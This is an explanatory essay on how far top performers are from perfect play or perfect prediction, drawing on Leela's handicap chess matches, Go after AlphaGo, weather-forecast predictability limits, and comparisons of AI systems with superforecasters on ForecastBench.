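- Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, played matches at three different handicaps. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds versions, described them in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).
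- Joel Benjamin played eight slow games at knight odds, which Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced as the first such exhibition match.
- Jeffery Xiong took up a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights, a net handicap of about five pawns. The results appear in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

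The table shows their results alongside those from Jerusalem. "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game, plus two seconds for each move.

| Year | Opponent | Opponent's time | Handicap, in pawns | Leela's points – opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | Knight, about 3 | 15 – 3 |
| 2025 | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | Knight, about 3 | 14 – 2 |
| 2025 | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | Rook, about 4 | 9.5 – 4.5 |
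| 2025 | Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | Knight, about 3 | 3 – 4, with one game left |
| 2025 | Jerusalem players | 90 min + 30 s | Rook, about 4 | 22 – 9 |
| 2026 | Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | Queen for knight, about 5 | 14 – 20 |

In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, Alexander's figure is much too low. Nakamura lost heavily with an extra rook, even though he also moved first in eight of the 14 games. In the queen-for-knight challenge, grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the longer time limit, and only Xiong finished with a winning score. Nakamura only drew a match in which Leela started without its queen, although that was bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

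In slow games, the figure of 2.4 looks about right for the best players. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an even match at slow time limits would need an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Players rated near 2800 would then need a handicap smaller than a knight, and so less than three pawns. The evidence for these estimates is thin, especially at knight odds, where the project relies on a single win against an international master. But the estimates fit the result against Benjamin, who was rated about 2470. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports that he led 4–3, at which point he could no longer lose the match. Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, wrote in another discussion later that year that Leela would lose to the top players in slow games even at knight odds.

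Part of the handicap may reflect Leela's skill at confusing people rather than the accuracy of its play. A player who starts a rook down should lose to perfect play, so Leela can win only if the opponent makes serious mistakes, and the odds versions try to provoke them. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this approach with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is the safest strategy, but against someone who plays rock too often you win more by playing paper. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes on his website that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension.

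Kaufman thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. He argues that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be outnumbered 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. In any case, the players did make mistakes. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

Nobody knows how much larger the handicap could become. When Alexander put the question to an AI model, its answer was that perfect play would probably be worth three to five pawns against grandmasters and that no machine could ever give them a queen as a handicap. He could not follow the reasoning, but he advises readers not to make much of this because he knows nothing about chess. The queen-for-knight games have already reached the top of that range in blitz, while the best players are still at the bottom of it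 in slow games.

### Why draws hide differences near perfect play

In chess without a handicap, results become less informative as both sides improve. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, said in the 19th century that this was the accepted view. But 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, according to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). A small mistake usually isn't enough to lose, so two players who make only small mistakes will keep drawing, even if one of them makes far fewer.

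Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use engines, and their games now usually end in draws. In the world championship final that ended in 2022, they drew 119 of 136 games, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*. One competitor lost 13 of the other 17, and without his games the draw rate was 97%. By 2025, the draw rate had reached about 98% in many tournaments, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), and organisers were about to test a scoring system that distinguishes better draws from worse ones.

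Suppose two players draw 98 games out of 100 and the better one wins the other two. She scores 51 points, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of only 7 rating points. She could be playing almost perfectly while her opponent makes several small errors a game, and their ratings would still be almost the same. A handicap avoids this problem because the game starts from a position where careful play isn't enough for a draw.

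A high draw rate also doesn't prove that the players are close to perfect, because opponents who consult similar engines may overlook the same moves.

### Teams of people and chess engines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a computer play as a team, sometimes called centaur chess. The best-known example is a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with machines could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

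The result comes from one tournament, and luck can decide a few games. The winners also used several machines, so we can't tell how much of their success came from their own judgment and how much from extra calculation. Kasparov nevertheless argued until at least 2017 that such teams were better than the strongest computer alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says humans stopped contributing around 2013, but gives no evidence for that date.

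Correspondence chess suggests a later one, at least for players with plenty of time. Jon Edwards, who won the championship final mentioned above, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In a 2017 game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he played a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game. People and engines had both missed its strength because it seems to lose a piece. Edwards had the idea and an engine confirmed it. In another game, engines of the time preferred a move that won a pawn but led to an endgame where the extra pawn was useless. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

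Edwards says this became very hard once engines began to use neural networks, which learn to judge positions instead of relying mainly on search. He won only two games in the championship final, one because of a clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance a single pawn. Completing the plan would have taken more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He changed plans, but the game was still drawn.

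A freestyle player who writes as Ozymandias describes a similar change in *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?*. By 2012 he had stopped losing games, apart from one in 2014. In a later tournament, the top 20 entrants drew more than 99% of their games against each other. He then matched that performance in much faster games, using a laptop processor and public collections of opening moves.

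The human contribution ended at different times for different kinds of chess. In quick games a person has little time to do more than accept the engine's move, whereas a patient researcher was still finding wins in 2017. Even Edwards's victories came against other people with engines, not against an engine playing alone. They show that his ideas improved on the engines' first choices, but they don't measure how much a team gained over its own machine. Nearly every game is now drawn, so results can no longer show whether a person adds nothing or adds too little to win.

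### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. A year later a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Ke Jie said afterwards that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". No professional had beaten AlphaGo Master, but within months AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, beat it 89–11. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 360 points.

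*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero is rated 5,185 and that no human player has exceeded 3,900. With that gap, the best human would be expected to score about one point in 1,600 games. People would lose every match, so nobody could measure the gap directly, and the program's rating depends on games against other programs.

The distance looks smaller when measured in handicap stones. Before 2016, Go professionals often guessed that they would need two to four extra stones against a perfect opponent. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played three games against the South Korean program HanDol. He lost the game without a handicap, and won one and lost one with two extra stones. These results are consistent with the old guess, although two handicap games are a tiny sample and HanDol was not a perfect player. Professionals may have had a fair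 idea of the overall distance while being wrong about many of the moves they thought were best.

The best evidence about those moves comes from *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The researchers analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100. They then tracked these scores over time, allowing for differences among players.

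The quality of professional Go play changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, though Shin and colleagues had expected more improvement. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Full-time professionals had been on a plateau well below the limit, although an observer in 2015 could have concluded from 65 years of nearly level play that they were close to it.

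Players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the point at which each game's sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in their records. That point should come later as the records grow, and it did before 2016, but afterwards it came much earlier.

New moves also became better. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game lowered the player's winning chances by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which left new moves less than 0.1 points worse than other moves.

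Perhaps the professionals had merely memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which stage almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Quality rose there too.
- They examined replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would be useless, and again found improvement.
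- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

So memorisation may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017. Shin and colleagues also did not establish that playing new moves caused the improvement in quality.

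Like the Michigan infection study, a comparison of years before and after 2016 has no control group. Bilalić and colleagues describe another study that partly makes up for this. Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Other research they cite found that the quality of play levelled off again less than two years after a free program appeared, about two percentage points higher than before. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

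Chess shows no such jump. Bilalić and colleagues examined more than 11.6 million moves by elite players, including the top 20 players of each period from 1985 to 2021, and found mostly steady improvement. The youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became common, but neural-network engines had not yet made a significant difference to the best players. One likely reason is that chess players had already been learning from strong engines for 20 years, whereas Go players went very quickly from having no useful machine teacher to having a superhuman one.

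### Whether speed and self-play make games misleading

Narayanan and Kapoor object that chess is unusual because speed decides the outcome. Another common objection is that a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result, which is impossible in most real work. Both objections are about how machines became so strong, which is a separate question from how far the best people were from perfect play.

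Self-play mainly explains how machines became strong. Some of Alexander's draft readers cited it in objecting to his use of chess as a yardstick for forecasting, and he replied that it bears on how hard such a machine is to build. His reply is correct but incomplete. When Nakamura loses with an extra rook, he has made serious mistakes, however his opponent learned to play. But self-play matters a great deal for predicting whether machines will reach the limit in another field, because a program cannot rerun an election a million times to see who wins.

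People play much better with more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its human opponents at rook odds played about 600 rating points better in slow games than in blitz. Some of the enormous handicaps that engines give people in blitz therefore reflect only how little a person can work out in a few seconds. A fair test of human understanding should give people plenty of time.

For decades before engines were of much use, correspondence chess gave players days to think about a move. Edwards recently checked his old correspondence games with neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. He had considered many of these games among his best, so he had evidently not noticed the errors in the years since, and more time would have helped only if he had known what to look for.

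The professionals' improvement at Go also shows that some of what they had lacked was knowledge. They chose better moves after 2016, although they did not start thinking faster and had no computer beside them during their games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses the term "machine-unique knowledge" for what a machine has learned and people have not. Its example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

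Speed still helped produce this knowledge, because the programs needed a vast number of games to discover it. People could then learn some of it and use it at their own pace. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will improve along with AI, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that people mainly lack speed, even in the games meant to illustrate that idea.

The gap between the best players and perfect play may not be the same size in forecasting, because chess and Go have no irreducible error. Both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so every lost half-point is avoidable in principle.

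## The limit on weather forecasts and how it was estimated

Weather forecasts contain irreducible error, and meteorologists have used theory to estimate how far ahead anyone could forecast. They also check forecasts against the actual weather every day, so we can compare the record with the estimated limit. Forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are useful up to about 10 days ahead, and the usual estimate of the limit is about 15 days. A recent experiment with a machine-learned model has called that estimate into question.

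### How errors in the starting state grow

A computer forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses the laws of physics to calculate how that state will change. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and the error grows as the forecast runs. While the error is small, it grows in proportion to its size, like a debt with compound interest. If the initial error is E₀ and the growth rate is k per day, the error after t days is:

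E(t) = E₀ × e^(kt)

The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size that its users can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the useful horizon T:

T = (1/k) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

The error doubles every 0.693/k days, since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose it doubles every two days, the starting temperatures are wrong by half a degree, and users can tolerate an error of 4 degrees. The error reaches 4 degrees after three doublings, so the forecast is useful for six days. If better instruments halve the initial error to a quarter of a degree, it takes four doublings to reach 4 degrees, and the forecast is useful for eight days. Each further halving of the initial error adds two days.

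Extending a forecast from 6 days to 16 therefore requires halving the observation error five times, which means making observations 32 times as accurate. But the formula sets no limit on forecast length, because accurate enough observations would allow a forecast for any date.

The two-week figure originally came from a calculation of this kind. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1982) described the usual method, which is to run a model from two similar starting states, treat one run as the truth, and measure how quickly the other departs from it. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Two weeks is 2.8 doublings, enough to multiply an error by seven. But by the formula, halving the initial error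 would have extended the horizon from 14 days to 19, so the formula does not explain why better observations could not keep extending it.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

Lorenz (1969) explained the limit in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, arguing that errors grow faster in small weather features than in large ones. An error in the position of a single cloud soon makes the forecast of that cloud worthless, then spreads to the forecast of the surrounding storm, and eventually to forecasts of weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Better observations confine the initial error to smaller features, where it grows faster, so each improvement extends the useful forecast by less than the last.

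Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 1,000 km across to features twice as large, and that this time halves whenever the starting size halves. Removing the errors at 1,000 km would extend the forecast by five days, at 500 km by another two and a half, and at 250 km by another one and a quarter. Because each gain is half the one before, the total would never exceed 10 days, even if observers removed every error down to the size of a butterfly. A running record could likewise fall forever by ever smaller amounts without falling far.

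Whether the steps shrink depends on how the wind's energy is divided among features of different sizes. Suppose the energy falls off as n^(−p), where n is the number of waves that fit around the globe, and an error takes about as long to spread to the next size up as a swirl of air takes to turn over. Halving the feature size then multiplies the time for each step by 2^(−(3−p)/2). If p is 5/3, each step takes 63% as long as the one before, and all the steps together take 2.7 times as long as the first. If p is 3, every step takes equally long, so the total time has no limit. Sun and Zhang (2020), in *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability*, connect error growth with the observed atmosphere, where p is about 3 for large weather systems and about 5/3 for smaller features. The smaller features therefore make the limit finite.

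Lorenz estimated that forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems, and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that his better-known 1963 model could not have produced such estimates because it does not describe how motions of different sizes interact. That model shows ordinary chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially, making longer forecasts harder but not impossible. People also cite this kind of chaos as a limit on political forecasts.

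The 1969 argument had weaknesses too. The main objection, identified in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for an energy pattern with p = 5/3, even for large weather systems. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms and found that errors in the largest features dominated from the start, so the smallest scales may often matter less in practice. Lorenz (1975) himself wrote that the theory guaranteeing an eventual loss of predictability does not show how quickly it happens. Meteorologists needed realistic models to estimate that.

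### A day of useful range per decade

Meteorologists often score a forecast by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5 km up. They subtract the normal height for the season from both the forecast and observed heights, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences across the map. By convention, a forecast is useful if the correlation is at least 60%.

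On this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of range per decade, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the useful range at about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier. They also report that five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks had smaller errors in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

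One cause was better observations, especially from satellites. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has fewer ground stations and weather balloons, used to be much worse than those for the northern hemisphere, but by 2015 they were almost as good. Satellites mostly measure radiation, but a forecast needs temperatures and winds. Forecasters therefore use data assimilation, which searches for a starting state from which the model reproduces recent observations as closely as possible, while also taking account of the previous forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced an advanced version in 1997, after more than ten years of development. More powerful computers made this search possible. They also allowed finer grids, better treatment of clouds, and ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states.

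Researchers can partly separate these causes by rerunning forecasts with an old system. In a 2013 evaluation, ECMWF used a version from 2006–07 and found that the old version's scores had risen by about 1.5% per decade since 2001, most likely because of better observations. Improvements beyond that came from changes to the forecasting system, although an old system may benefit less from new instruments than a new one.

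A failed forecast for Europe in February 2014 shows how much one gap in the observations can matter. Bauer and colleagues traced much of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When the model was rerun with that region held close to the best later estimate, the error over Europe six days into the forecast fell by about half.

New satellites raise the ceiling by adding information, as the road sensors did for the taxi dispatchers. Better assimilation and computing bring forecasts closer to the ceiling set by existing information. Neither can take forecasts past Lorenz's limit, because no improvement in the observations could raise the ceiling above it.

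### Measuring the distance to the limit

Zhang and colleagues estimated this limit with ECMWF's physical model, which had a grid spacing of about 9 km. They chose three starting dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016, and ran two sets of ten forecasts from each. The starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the observations in one set, and by a tenth as much in the other. They used the same model throughout, so all the differences between forecasts came from the starting states.

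After 10 to 12 days, the forecasts with realistic differences in their starting states were about as unlike one another as randomly chosen days of the season. Those with the smaller differences took 14 to 15 days to diverge that much. In one case, two forecasts with nearly identical starting states showed very different weather 15 days later. One had extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out to be normal or slightly warm, and neither predicted the cold that hit northern Europe.

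The growth of the differences closely followed this equation, where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

The term αε is the familiar exponential growth. The term β represents errors that spread up from small features such as thunderstorms, and it keeps the error growing even when ε is almost zero. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth at the maximum. While the error is well below the maximum, the useful horizon is approximately:

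T = (1/α) × ln[(tolerable error + β/α) / (initial error + β/α)]

The quantity β/α acts like an extra initial error that no instrument can remove. In the earlier example, the initial error was half a degree, the tolerable error was 4 degrees, and errors doubled every two days. If β/α is a twentieth of a degree, the forecast is useful for 5.8 days. Observations ten times as accurate would extend this to 10.7 days, another tenfold improvement to 12.4, and perfect observations to only 12.7.

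Zhang and colleagues also found diminishing returns. They estimated that halving the initial error would add about two days. If each further halving added that much, a tenfold reduction would add 6.6 days, but they found a gain of at most five. They also found that smaller features become unpredictable sooner, in less than 3 days for features under 200 km across and less than 10 days for those under 1,000 km. Averages over longer periods and larger areas can stay predictable for more than two weeks, so the limit depends on what is being forecast.

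The estimate assumes that errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. A second model with a 3 km grid gave similar results, but the researchers had the resources for only one pair of ten-day runs. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the methods and experiments, which prompted *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). Zhang and colleagues accept that better models could change the figure, but they think finer models are more likely to shorten the limit than extend it.

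### AI weather models and human corrections

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now beat the best physical models on many common measures. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found this advantage for forecasts up to 10 days ahead, and reports that a trained model can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physical one.

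This lead matters for the argument about human limits because the AI models achieve it without better observations of today's weather, so decades of expert work on physical models evidently left some of the available information unused. But the lead has not dramatically extended how far ahead forecasts are useful. In a test by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model, stayed useful for 9.3 days. That is close to the 10 days that Zhang and colleagues gave for physical models, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

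AI models also do worse in some important cases. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that these models fail to forecast unprecedented extremes, and cite a 2026 study in which physical models better predicted record-breaking events. Many AI models produce forecasts that are too smooth and underestimate extreme wind and rain. One reason is that the usual score squares each error, which penalises a sharp forecast that misplaces a storm more heavily than a blurred one. AI models also depend on physical models for training data, because ERA5, the standard record of past weather, combines observations with a physical model to fill the gaps.

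Human forecasters still correct what models produce, but how much they appear to add depends on what their forecasts are compared with. If a model always forecasts clear nights in one valley two degrees too warm, a forecaster who knows this can beat the model by subtracting two degrees, but so can a formula fitted to the model's past errors. Bauer and colleagues note that this kind of calibration reduces a model's biases. A fair test of the forecaster's contribution therefore compares her forecast with the calibrated model's, which she can improve on only by using information the formula lacks, such as the fact that a local instrument is faulty. Meteorologists used to work out the starting state from weather charts, but data assimilation now does this automatically.

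### The experiment that went beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim used an AI model, GraphCast, to search for better starting states. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. Because it is a neural network, researchers can calculate how a small change to any number in the starting state would affect the error days later. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. They began with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthened them.

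They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. At ten days, the mean squared error fell by 86% on average, so the typical error was about 63% smaller. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the search to 32 days using more precise arithmetic. These forecasts stayed above the 60% correlation for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in the starting state.

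The search used the weather the forecasts were supposed to predict, so they were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, and they have no way yet to find them in real time. Even so, if Lorenz's argument is correct and the limit is two weeks, no starting state should give accurate forecasts for so long.

The main doubt is whether the search found a more accurate description of the atmosphere or just numbers that made GraphCast produce the known answer. Some of the adjustments look physically realistic. On average, they strengthen the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this circulation. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each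 date. The adjusted states helped Pangu-Weather much less than GraphCast, reducing error at four days by 21%, compared with 62%.

In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and made small changes to GraphCast itself for each of 36 dates. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Using a different set of changes for each day of the forecast raised the reduction to 87%. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real correction and how much was overfitting, which means adjusting a model to one known outcome in ways that don't help with others. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer limit.

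They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well. The resulting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. These gains are more likely to come from correcting real errors in the original estimates, though the two models could share flaws.

### Whether AI models grow small errors too slowly

AI models may also be unsuitable for measuring the limit, because they lack the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. In a physical model, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that very small differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models they tested, differences grew at a slower, steady rate no matter how small they were at first. In the equation above, this corresponds to a β close to zero. Comparing two runs of such a model could therefore fail to reveal a finite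 limit even if the real atmosphere has one.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the problem to training data that leave out small, fast changes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but did not reproduce the rapid growth of errors. A network trained on the complete data reproduced it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

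Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days but had faster error growth. This comparison is less clear than the one with the artificial system because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, giving its own mistakes more chances to accumulate.

Chen and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical model with four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. They concluded that the AI models are poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. At a scale of about 400 km, however, three of the four began with differences that had already reached their maximum. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and AI, could have shown the growth at that scale, and it did not. The study also covered only one starting date.

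Slow error growth cannot by itself explain the 30-day result, because Vonich and Hakim compared GraphCast with the real weather and not with another run of the same model. If small disturbances make large weather patterns unpredictable within two weeks, forecasts from a model that ignores those disturbances should diverge from the real weather by then, whatever the starting state. Small disturbances may affect large patterns only weakly, which is the explanation Vonich and Hakim favoured in their first study. Alternatively, because the search used the later weather, it may have built the effects of later disturbances into the starting state. If forecasts from a starting state chosen without the later weather remained useful well beyond two weeks, that would support the first explanation.

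## Whether forecasts of world events can get much better

Forecasts of elections, wars and prices contain irreducible error, as weather forecasts do, but no theory predicts how large it is. Researchers have to estimate the limit on accuracy from how well people, markets and machines forecast. By December 2026, the best AI systems had become about as accurate as teams of skilled forecasters, but no test had shown them to be clearly better. AI may be about to pass people, or both may be close to the same limit.

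### The best score a forecaster can expect

Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening, and a forecaster puts its chance at f. Her Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, so on average she can expect:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

She could avoid the error (f − p)² by forecasting p, but no forecast can reduce the term p(1 − p). If p is 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

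An error of ten percentage points therefore worsens the expected score by only 0.01, so luck can easily outweigh it. When such an event happens, a forecaster who said 70% beats a rival who said 60% by 0.07, but when it doesn't, she loses by 0.13. They would have to answer about 340 independent questions of this kind before her expected lead was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

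It is harder still to measure how far she is from the best possible score, because nobody observes p. An election takes place only once, and its result doesn't reveal how likely that result was. A long record can show that a forecaster is calibrated, but a calibrated forecaster may still be far from the best possible score. It rains or snows in New York on about 121 days a year, so a forecast of 33% every day is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose a dry day for a picnic.

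Suppose a forecaster says 70% on each of 100 political questions, and 70 of the events happen. Her Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better, and it would be the same in each of three cases that leave different room for improvement. If every event had a 70% chance, 0.21 is the limit. If half had a 90% chance and half had a 50% chance, a forecaster who knew which were which could have averaged 0.17. If the available information was enough to know every answer, a forecaster could have scored zero.

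The limit also depends on the available information, as the taxi firm's road sensors showed, so any estimate of the limit has to hold that information fixed.

### From pundits to expert teams

In the AI Futures Project's history of forecasting, pundits came first and superforecasters later surpassed them. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary participants in forecasting tournaments could 60 days ahead.

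Combining many people's forecasts also works well. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. The Community Prediction has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

Selected professionals do better than this crowd. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander places forecasters on a rough scale based on Metaculus results, where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He gives the crowd 25 and the Metaculus Pros, whom the site chooses for their records, 35. He gives Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters who use good tools, 40 to 50. He thinks people in 2010 would probably have guessed that 35 was close to the maximum.

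Samotsvety's lead is uncertain because the figure of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement. A reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic in ordinary conditions. If so, the latest step was only a third of the size calculated from the team's own figures.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The main comparison between AI and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and more often concern one-off events.

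Early in 2026, superforecasters still led AI systems on both kinds of question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that they scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8, on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

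For overall accuracy, the institute tested whether each leading system differed from the superforecasters by more than chance would explain. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in the direction tested, 41% of the time. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it, and they give no evidence that AI is better.

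The comparison also relies on predictions that superforecasters made in 2024 on different questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would perform on the newer ones. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from that round appear to have been available by early December.

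### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its objections are sound. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch argues that a fair test needs people and machines to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring rules. The company has invited the leading AI laboratories to take part in such a test, but none had accepted at the time of his post.

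Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was chiefly about teams. The human score on ForecastBench is still better than a typical superforecaster's, because it uses the median of the group's forecasts. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it unfair to compare a single AI model with that median, since a group's median usually beats most of its members. The human standard in ForecastBench therefore lies somewhere between a superforecaster working alone and a team that discusses the questions.

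Another objection is that some market questions don't resemble the unfamiliar political problems that Good Judgment's clients bring. Good Judgment points out that one was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. The systems may also copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A system that copies a good market will score well without adding to what the traders already know.

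The company's best example comes from the Financial Times, which compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s.

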